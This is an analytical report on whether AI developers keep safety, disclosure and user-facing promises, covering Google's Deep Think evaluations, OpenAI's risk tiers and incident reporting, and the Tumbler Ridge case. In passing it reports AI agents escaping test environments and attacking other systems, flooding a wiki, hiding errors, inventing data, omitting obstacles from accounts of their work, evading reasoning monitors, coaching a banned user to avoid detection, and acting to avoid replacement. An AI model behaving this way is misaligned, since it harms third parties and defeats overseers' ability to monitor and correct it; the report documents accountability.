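Google published no new risk evaluation with the update. When The Midas Project asked why, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has only one sentence on Deep Think's severe-risk results, which describes them as consistent with the standard model's. Gallagher reports that, after a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was "safe to launch".

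Google contradicted the first explanation within a week. Its announcement *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, published when the model was released on 19 February, called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now lists the February scores under the 3.1 name. Google built 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson may have been imprecise rather than dishonest. Either way, Google referred the public to tests of a different model for seven days.

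The evidence better supports the second explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The evaluation found that the model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, it had passed an alert threshold set below the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro had.

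Google kept its promise to re-evaluate, but the timing can't be verified because the card dates these results only to February 2026. Google may have finished the tests before 12 February, or it may have run some of them while people were already using the update. The framework did not expressly require the company to assess an updated version before release, but a later assessment would not protect people who used the update in the meantime.

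Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that after Google corrected its first statement, it maintained that the framework had not required new tests, although Google had run some. Mowshowitz called both this position and the delay in sharing results unacceptable.

There is a reasonable argument on Google's side. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power people use for each answer. Outsiders can already get more from an existing model by using more computing power, so Brown thinks developers should test for that from the start. A mode like Deep Think would then add little risk of its own. Google's cybersecurity results fit this view: once the testers accounted for cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. But Brown made the argument when people still believed that only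 the mode had changed. Google had also changed the underlying model, and Brown's argument doesn't justify skipping tests of that change.

Google had handled a similar release differently six months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" from the models it had already tested.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised in April, no longer requires a full assessment just because a model's performance has materially increased. Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The 2025 version gave this concern as the reason for reassessing, but the new version makes it a second condition, and Google judges whether it is met. Whatever prompted the change, it would make Google's position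 in February much easier to defend.

The new condition could spare the company pointless tests, and the framework allows lighter checks to help decide whether a full one is needed. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because it adds lower risk thresholds and stricter security. But Google's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process", which would not tell a reader that the promise is narrower. The Seoul commitments call for companies to explain such changes publicly.

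### What a retest can establish

OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days, and Grok's public posts improved within weeks. Users could see both faults and notice when they went away. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 verified Google's score, so outsiders could confirm that performance had jumped, but they had to rely on Google to learn what the company did next.

Reuters tested Grok without xAI's help. A retest with fixed prompts is strong evidence because anyone can send a system the same requests before and after a promised fix and compare the answers. Three rival chatbots refused the prompts, so xAI can't argue that refusal was technically impossible. X had promised to prevent such images, so each one Grok produced counts against the company, at least on the broader reading of the promise. Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts, which is too many to dismiss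 as a rare lapse, even in a small sample.

The same sample is too small to establish whether Grok improved between the two rounds. If nothing had changed, a gap as large as the one between 82% and 67% would appear by chance about one time in ten. That calculation treats every prompt as a separate trial, but reporters sometimes sent several in one conversation, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Testers would need about 140 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size. They would also need to use the same prompts both times. Reuters can't have done this exactly, because its second round had 12 fewer prompts.

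A company can change a chatbot between tests without telling anyone, so a result holds only for the dates of the test. xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had done so. A company could also block the published prompts without fixing the underlying fault, so a good retest needs newly worded prompts as well as the original ones. After a rollback like OpenAI's, outsiders may no longer have the faulty version to compare with the corrected one.

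A retest also does not measure how common the harm is. The reporters chose requests that Grok should have refused, so 82% is not the share of ordinary requests that produced abusive images. AI Forensics' sample of real conversations comes closer to measuring everyday use, but nobody can repeat those 2,000 conversations to check whether a fix worked.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests that Google promised. For its 2025 Deep Think model, Google withheld details of the threat scenarios behind its weapons tests to prevent misuse, which is a sound reason for secrecy. But Google could disclose the date it completed each evaluation and the exact version it tested without giving an attacker anything useful. If the February model card had included those dates and versions, outsiders would know whether Google tested the Deep Think update before releasing it.

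## Do AI developers publish the results they said they would publish?

A promise to publish is the easiest kind to check, because outsiders can see whether the document was published by the promised date without access to the company's tests. In the two best-known disputes, both companies published something, but Google's document came three weeks after the model, and OpenAI's documents lacked ratings described in its own framework.

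### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card because it considered the release "experimental" (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). The executive said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

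By that standard Google was early, since the model became generally available in June. But users faced the same risks whether Google called the model experimental or finished.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments (TIME, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had checked its models.

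It is hard to show from the text alone that late reporting breached the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, but they set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. The 2023 White House pledge was more specific, calling for a report on every significant new model release. It gave no date either, but the natural reading is that the report should come out with the release, because people need the information when they decide whether to rely on the model. "Kept late" is therefore a fair label for a late report under the White House pledge.

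### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic avoided this ambiguity by committing in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a risk report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026, alongside version 3.0 of the policy, so the next was due by late August.

The February report doesn't show whether Anthropic kept to the schedule for the rest of the year. That depends on whether Anthropic published a second report by late August that covered all the required models, rather than just one new model.

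### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For three of the four categories, OpenAI defines tiers 1 to 3, with higher tiers for more dangerous abilities.

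The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the watchdog considers this at least three violations of California's SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million each. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that companies can choose the rules but must then follow them.

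OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The system cards did contain ratings under that framework, including the highest rating, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

This reply explains why OpenAI used the older ratings but doesn't say where to find the new ones. It also doesn't mention OpenAI's statement in the governance framework that this framework, not the Preparedness Framework, is the one it adopted to comply with SB 53. That statement matters for the legal argument.

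OpenAI's best defence is that its commitment is looser than Forlini describes. Forlini says the company committed to assigning every new model a tier in each of the four categories, but OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it considers too new a field, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It promises that at a model's launch it will give details of its assessments, either in the system card or "in other reporting". Those details need not include a tier or appear in a system card.

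Other passages support The Midas Project's view. OpenAI commits to testing each covered model before deployment for signs that it has reached a new tier, and to reviewing the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did both, it should have reached a view on the tiers for all three releases, at least for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI also treats its model reports as the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. In those reports, a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework and their results, and a tier looks very much like one of those results. If OpenAI decided that tiers were not appropriate or practicable for these models, it could have explained that in one sentence in each system card.

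The omission matters more for some risks than for others. OpenAI was still using the older ratings for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026 in two versions, Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings from the system card.

| Risk category in the governance framework | Tiers defined | Closest rating for GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 to 3 | Critical for cybersecurity |
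| Weapons | 1 to 3 | High for biological and chemical abilities |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly exploratory | High for AI self-improvement (Astra only) |

Readers can roughly work out the missing tier for the first two categories. OpenAI's description of Tier 3 for cyberattacks closely matches its older definition of "Critical", and Tier 2 for weapons closely matches "High" for biological and chemical threats. Forlini reports that the system cards had no section corresponding to any of the four categories. That is true of the section names, but some of the contents do correspond.

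Loss of control is different because the rating for self-improvement covers only part of it. The Midas Project drew particular attention to this gap because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does include relevant evidence, in long sections on alignment and monitorability. Monitorability means how well people or other software can detect misbehaviour, for example by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. However, the system card does not state OpenAI's overall conclusion from this evidence.

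One ability that OpenAI associates with Tier 2 for loss of control is reliably evading detection, including by monitors that read a model's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 card reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitors "in some tests". Readers can't tell from these results whether Astra falls well short of reliable evasion or OpenAI thinks it is close to the Tier 2 threshold.

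Secrecy doesn't justify leaving the tiers out. A tier is a single number, and OpenAI already announces when a model reaches the highest rating for cyberattacks, which is about as sensitive.

The promise to publish details of the assessments is best described as partly kept. Outsiders can't verify whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. The Midas Project's legal claim is plausible, but it may depend on how much discretion a court thinks the words "where appropriate and practicable" give the company.

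California has since sued OpenAI, though mainly over other conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption. Its introduction alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies in how it secured and supervised its tests. A ruling on those points would not necessarily settle what a system card must contain. OpenAI could also resolve that question itself by publishing the tiers or rewriting the framework. It has promised to publish any material change to the framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

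### Publishing bad news

Companies do publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September 2026, the day the model launched. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI accepted that it would need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from accounts of their work. It also reported that resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) had worsened before it adjusted the models. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of the company, credited it with reporting such findings plainly.

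Incidents are harder to report than poor test results, because an incident may have harmed someone outside the company. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These were mostly experiments, so they fall outside post-deployment commitments strictly defined, but they are still good evidence of how companies behave when they have something embarrassing to disclose and outsiders have reason to want to know.

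Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its Claude models they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

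Anthropic published this unflattering account under its own name. The account is evidence that the company kept a promise only if Anthropic had promised to report incidents of this kind. Outsiders also can't tell from the disclosure dates how quickly Anthropic acted. They would need to know when each incident happened, when staff discovered it and when the company told the organisation affected.

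OpenAI's record is more mixed. In July, agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California complaint. OpenAI maintains that it learned of it only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The company publicly disclosed the agents' escape that month.

OpenAI did not disclose another episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not made the episode public.

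The evidence for how long OpenAI had known comes from journalists, not from any published record. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The article also gives OpenAI some excuse, because the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of unwanted posts fits neither category neatly. OpenAI could have thought, with some reason, that it had no duty to report. It could still have told people voluntarily, and it has since said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information.

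On 5 September, OpenAI then made a promise that outsiders could check, to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour "in the coming weeks". It did so within two weeks. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported on 17 September that OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents under the framework, in which its models had hidden errors and made up data, among other things. OpenAI fairly clearly kept this promise, although it made it only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode.

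Six incidents may be a small part of the total. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but reported no reply when the suit was announced on 16 November (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

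The figures of six and 80 measure different things. The six were new disclosures, added to those OpenAI had already made, and covered several kinds of misaligned behaviour. The 80 or more were losses of control in tests, some of which may have been brief and harmless. The comparison still shows why a list of incidents is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. If a company chooses which incidents to publish, readers learn nothing about the ones it leaves out, however detailed the published accounts are.

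The companies with emission targets created a similar problem when they publicised the targets they met and stopped reporting on the others. An AI developer could avoid it by publishing the total number of incidents each quarter and its rule for what counts as an incident, without describing how any attack worked or naming a victim. It could just as safely publish the dates it discovered and disclosed each incident, which would let outsiders distinguish a company that spends a month investigating from one that delays disclosure to see whether anyone notices.

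Johnston, of The Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". The wiki episode supports the second point, since the public learned of it from researchers who had rebuilt deleted pages, and few incidents leave evidence that outsiders can trace.

### What companies reveal about use and impact

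Checking only whether companies kept particular promises can hide how much they never promised to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores major AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and what happens once people use them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the average scores.

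| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the average score fell 18 points, after rising 21 the year before. The drop may overstate how much information companies withdrew, because the 2025 edition added indicators on subjects such as usage data and monitoring and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. A harder index covering some new companies would lower the average even if every company in the earlier edition had published as much as before. The 2025 score is therefore stronger evidence of low disclosure than of a decline in disclosure.

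Stanford HAI finds major gaps in what AI developers disclose about training data, computing resources and impact after deployment. The first two concern work done before release, so the gaps exist both before and after a model comes out. Developers are more open about performance. Stanford HAI observes that nearly all leading developers report results on tests of what their models can do, but few report results on tests of responsible behaviour, such as fairness or factual accuracy.

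Every company that signed the White House commitments published some information about its models' abilities. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that such information helps to sell the models. A count of users who came to harm doesn't help sales, and it is harder to produce because a company may see a conversation without learning what the person did next, and may have to protect the privacy of the people concerned. These difficulties can justify an estimate with wide margins, but they don't explain why a company would publish nothing about how many people use a product and for what, since it can count this on its own servers.

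Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by collecting incidents themselves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts far more, with a peak of 435 in January 2026 alone. The counts differ partly because human editors review each case for the database, while the monitor collects news reports in many languages. Neither collection can replace the companies' own records. Stanford HAI notes that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and both collections depend on someone noticing the harm and making it public.

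## Do AI developers keep promises made to the people their products affect?

AI developers make some promises to particular groups, such as artists, paying subscribers, parents, or a town after a mass shooting. Five such promises, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, have enough of a public record to track. OpenAI launched parental controls on schedule, but it missed its deadline for a tool to let artists keep their work out of its training data. The other three promises are harder to judge. OpenAI promised "plenty" of notice before withdrawing a model but never defined how much that was. Most of what OpenAI promised after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and most of what Anthropic promised to do with its retired models happens out of public view.

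### An opt-out tool for artists

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and other owners identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could use them to train future models. The company planned to release it "by 2025", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (2024).

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* reported that OpenAI had not released the tool by early January 2025 and had stopped mentioning it. The company last commented on it in August 2024, when a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "still in development". A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." That recollection is consistent with OpenAI's silence, but it doesn't prove that nobody was working on the tool. There is no public sign that OpenAI has released it since, so the promise counts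 as dropped, though a release now would change that to "kept late".

An intellectual property lawyer told TechCrunch that Media Manager was an ambitious project, since even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted content on their own platforms, and the law differs from country to country. These difficulties could explain a long delay, but OpenAI could still have told creators that the tool was late.

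Creators could already opt out through a process OpenAI introduced with its image generator DALL-E 3, but they had to submit each work separately with a detailed description. This would have been impractical for a photographer with thousands of pictures. Media Manager mattered to creators mainly because it might have replaced this process with a practical one.

The tool would not have satisfied its critics even if it had arrived on time. It covered only future training, not works that OpenAI had already used. One musician compared this to a burglar asking victims to list what they would like left alone next time. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool, but that OpenAI's side would still use it to defend taking their work.

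OpenAI may have benefited from the announcement anyway. It was facing a string of copyright lawsuits at the time, including a new one from eight newspapers, and could point to Media Manager as evidence of good faith. Similarly, companies that announced share buybacks in the 1980s were rewarded long before anyone checked whether they had bought the shares. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, an AI research group, suggested that OpenAI's plan was only preparation for meeting European rules on copyright and AI. If that is right, the law would require part of what OpenAI was presenting as a favour to creators.

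### Notice before GPT-4o was withdrawn

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many subscribers objected. One said that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and that the change affected their ability to work as they were used to. Altman announced the next day that the model would return for paying users. The promise of "plenty of notice" followed on 12 August.

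On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Subscribers therefore had 15 days' notice.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since used what it learned from them to improve newer models. Users could now choose a friendlier style or adjust how warm ChatGPT sounded. The company acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people.

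The 0.1% figure may make the group look smaller than it was. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. The percentage also appears to cover all users, although Altman had restored the model only for paying users. The share of paying users who still chose GPT-4o must have been higher, but OpenAI did not publish it.

Low use is a good reason to retire a model, since keeping it running takes computing power that could serve more people. But it is a weaker reason for giving users short notice, because the few who still chose GPT-4o every day six months after GPT-5 came out were probably the ones who would find it hardest to give up.

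Developers who pay to build GPT-4o into their own software had longer to prepare, according to the dates in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements for developers.

| Version of GPT-4o | Who used it | Announced | Withdrawal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Subscribers | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Developers | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
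| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Developers | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |

OpenAI now promises developers at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises developers not to use them for critical work. ChatGPT subscribers also got about two weeks' notice before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. OpenAI may have introduced these written minimums for developers after that removal, but it had already given them three months' notice for one version of the model in November 2025.

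Treating developers and subscribers somewhat differently is reasonable, because a developer may have to rewrite and retest software, while a subscriber can switch to another model in the same window. But OpenAI had known since the previous August that some subscribers also had work to move, which was one of its reasons for restoring GPT-4o.

Safety concerns also supported withdrawing the model quickly. OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and in August the company admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, noted that people who rely on a chatbot for advice may need a more careful one, but that taking theirs away without warning could also hurt them. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for the timing in January.

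OpenAI seems to have partly kept the promise. It gave notice, which it had not done the first time, but 15 days is hard to call plenty when the company gives developers months. In the January announcement, OpenAI also promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", again without a minimum period.

### Parental controls and alerts

In September 2025, OpenAI published a 120-day plan for people who turn to ChatGPT in distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an enabler. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes plans to help more people in crisis, make emergency services easier to reach, connect users with contacts they trust, and protect teenagers.

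Most of what OpenAI announced was a plan rather than a commitment. OpenAI called it a preview and promised to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year". The 120 days ended on 31 December, but OpenAI couldn't clearly miss that deadline because it had promised only what was possible.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment on parental controls. It said that "within the next month" parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, set rules for how ChatGPT responded, switch off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI launched the controls on time, on 29 September 2025, 27 days after publishing the plan. It had also started using software to predict which users were under 18, and by late January 2026 the software was running in most of its markets.

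Two organisations tested the new controls that November. Zhu evaluated them for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, using a simulated teenager's account. Some safeguards worked as intended, but Zhu also found significant gaps in how ChatGPT established a user's age, delays before controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and problems with in-chat purchases.

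Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, tested the alerts by sending ChatGPT messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Warnings took between 24 hours and more than 48 to reach the linked parental account, and sometimes never came, the organization's Robbie Torney said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

These results don't necessarily show that OpenAI broke its promise. It promised to alert parents when the system detected acute distress, but it set no time limit. An alert two days later meets those terms, although it may be useless to a family in an emergency. When no alert came, OpenAI could say that the system had detected nothing. Because the promise covers only distress that OpenAI's own system detects, the company doesn't break it when the system misses a case, even though those are the cases where parents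 most need to know.

OpenAI has since set itself a more definite standard. On 18 August 2026 it began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger default protections. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content first and that "we aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt". Jonas told CNN that the company had enough staff to do this.

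An aim is weaker than a promise, but this one is easy to measure because the hour starts when the teenager sends the message. A tester could link two accounts, send prepared messages at different times, including nights and weekends, and record when each alert arrived. Twenty messages would be enough to distinguish a typical delay of an hour from one of a day.

Nobody has yet published such a test, and OpenAI has not published its own figures. Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety campaign group Fairplay, wants to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. He finds it hard to believe that the company has hired enough reviewers. Torney accepts that the alerts may have improved a great deal since November but thinks meeting the one-hour aim would probably require a global workforce, because teenagers in different countries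 talk about distress differently.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that the FOSI test predates the new product, so the test can't settle the matter either. According to the article, OpenAI still warns parents that changes to the controls may not take effect immediately and that some apply only to new conversations. The delay that Zhu found may therefore remain in some form.

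Altman's promise to try to contact the parents of suicidal teenagers covered more families than these alerts reach. In August 2026, OpenAI told Engadget that it currently limits alerts to parents with linked accounts. Parents who have never set up the controls therefore get no alerts, and Golin says the overwhelming majority of families have not set them up. OpenAI did not tell Engadget what it would do if it flagged an account with no linked parent. On this evidence, Altman has at best partly kept his promise.

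OpenAI can't easily find the parents of a user who has not named them, and contacting the wrong adult would expose something very private. But the company knew this when Altman made the promise, and could have written that it would contact only parents who had linked their accounts.

Faster alerts may not always help the teenager. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a professor who studies eating disorders, supports the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents involves the family, though some parents contribute to the problem. Golin thinks OpenAI should have tried the alerts with a smaller group first to find out whether they help teenagers. That would require following up with the families, which is much harder than measuring how long an alert takes.

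Other technology companies have also struggled to make such features work. In a study of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, cited by Engadget, the Cybersafety Research Center found that 51 (59%) either did not work as described or were difficult to use. The launch of a safety feature is therefore weak evidence that it protects children.

### The Tumbler Ridge commitments

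On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. Staff considered whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the account showed no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered only after the attack that the shooter had opened a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return.

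On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, responded in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with Canadian police, point users in distress to local help, improve its detection of banned users who come back, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. OpenAI would also work with the government on the company's criteria for alerting the police, including on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". O'Leary added that OpenAI had already made those criteria more flexible and would have reported the first account under the current ones.

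The police contact is the only one of these commitments that OpenAI could finish. The others were promises to continue, expand or strengthen something, and none had a date. Solomon immediately complained that OpenAI had given no "detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

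Solomon met Altman on 4 March and obtained more specific commitments. According to the minister's statement, quoted on the local news site (Ernst, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*), OpenAI would provide "a full report" on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders and repeat violators. It would also apply its new criteria to cases it had flagged in the past, and tell the police about any it should have reported. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) adds that the company would assess how to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing when it reviewed high-risk cases.

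The review of past cases may be the most valuable of these commitments, because it could identify another dangerous user before an attack, but it is also the one OpenAI was least willing to confirm. Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that OpenAI would not comment on the request. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson described other steps by email but did not specifically confirm this one. The public therefore has only the minister's account of a private promise, which is weaker than a public promise from OpenAI.

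OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many past cases it reviewed and how many it then passed to the police. Neither number would identify anyone, and O'Leary had already promised openness about reports to law enforcement.

Solomon had also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's model and advise the minister's office. On 10 April, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This went further than anything the other groups obtained, because a body independent of the company could see its internal rules.

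The result is not public. In July, the website of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute listed no report on OpenAI. Its first blog post, published that month, advised AI evaluators on what information to share. The institute may have reported privately, since Solomon had asked only for advice to the minister's office. There is also no public confirmation that OpenAI delivered its own "full report". Either document may exist, so neither undertaking can be verified.

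In late September, Mother Jones published the first detailed report on the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. Its reporter, Mark Follman, who had reviewed significant portions of the conversations, wrote that ChatGPT explained to the shooter why the first account had been flagged and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. Solomon's office said that the minister had not known of the specific conversations, as Karadeglija reported in *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (2026). The institute had access to OpenAI's protocols, but the minister had apparently not learned from this what ChatGPT said to the shooter. This doesn't contradict Solomon's earlier statement, because a company's rules for handling dangerous conversations are separate from the conversations.

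*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Follman as saying that OpenAI had declined for several months to answer any questions about the reporting, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If the systems had missed the account, OpenAI needed better detection, but if they had flagged it, the failure was in what staff did next. OpenAI has said that it has improved its detection of repeat violators, but it has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

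OpenAI also refused British Columbia's request for the shooter's chat history, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma. Weichel (2026) reported her statement in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* as the province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. OpenAI had given the second account to the police when it found it, and there can be good reasons to share such records with investigators but not with politicians. But OpenAI gave no reason in its brief reply to the lawsuit. It called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and police.

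Victims' families, survivors and witnesses have filed dozens of suits of their own. Some allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for 30 new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss many of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are and where a court could more easily compel some of the evidence.

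Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Sharma says OpenAI has not taken meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors and families, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sharma is suing the company and has an interest in saying so. But OpenAI could respond with evidence about its commitments, and so far it has mostly offered assurances.

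### Retired models and their users

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could run retired models again. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the results in a post-deployment report. The report would include any preferences the model expressed about future models, but Anthropic did not promise to act on them.

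People who have grown attached to a particular model are affected stakeholders on any definition. Whether the model is one too depends on whether it has interests that count morally, and nobody has settled that question. Anthropic treats it as open, but also gave reasons for the promises that don't depend on the answer: some users value a specific model, researchers may want to study old ones, and in some tests Claude models had acted to avoid being replaced.

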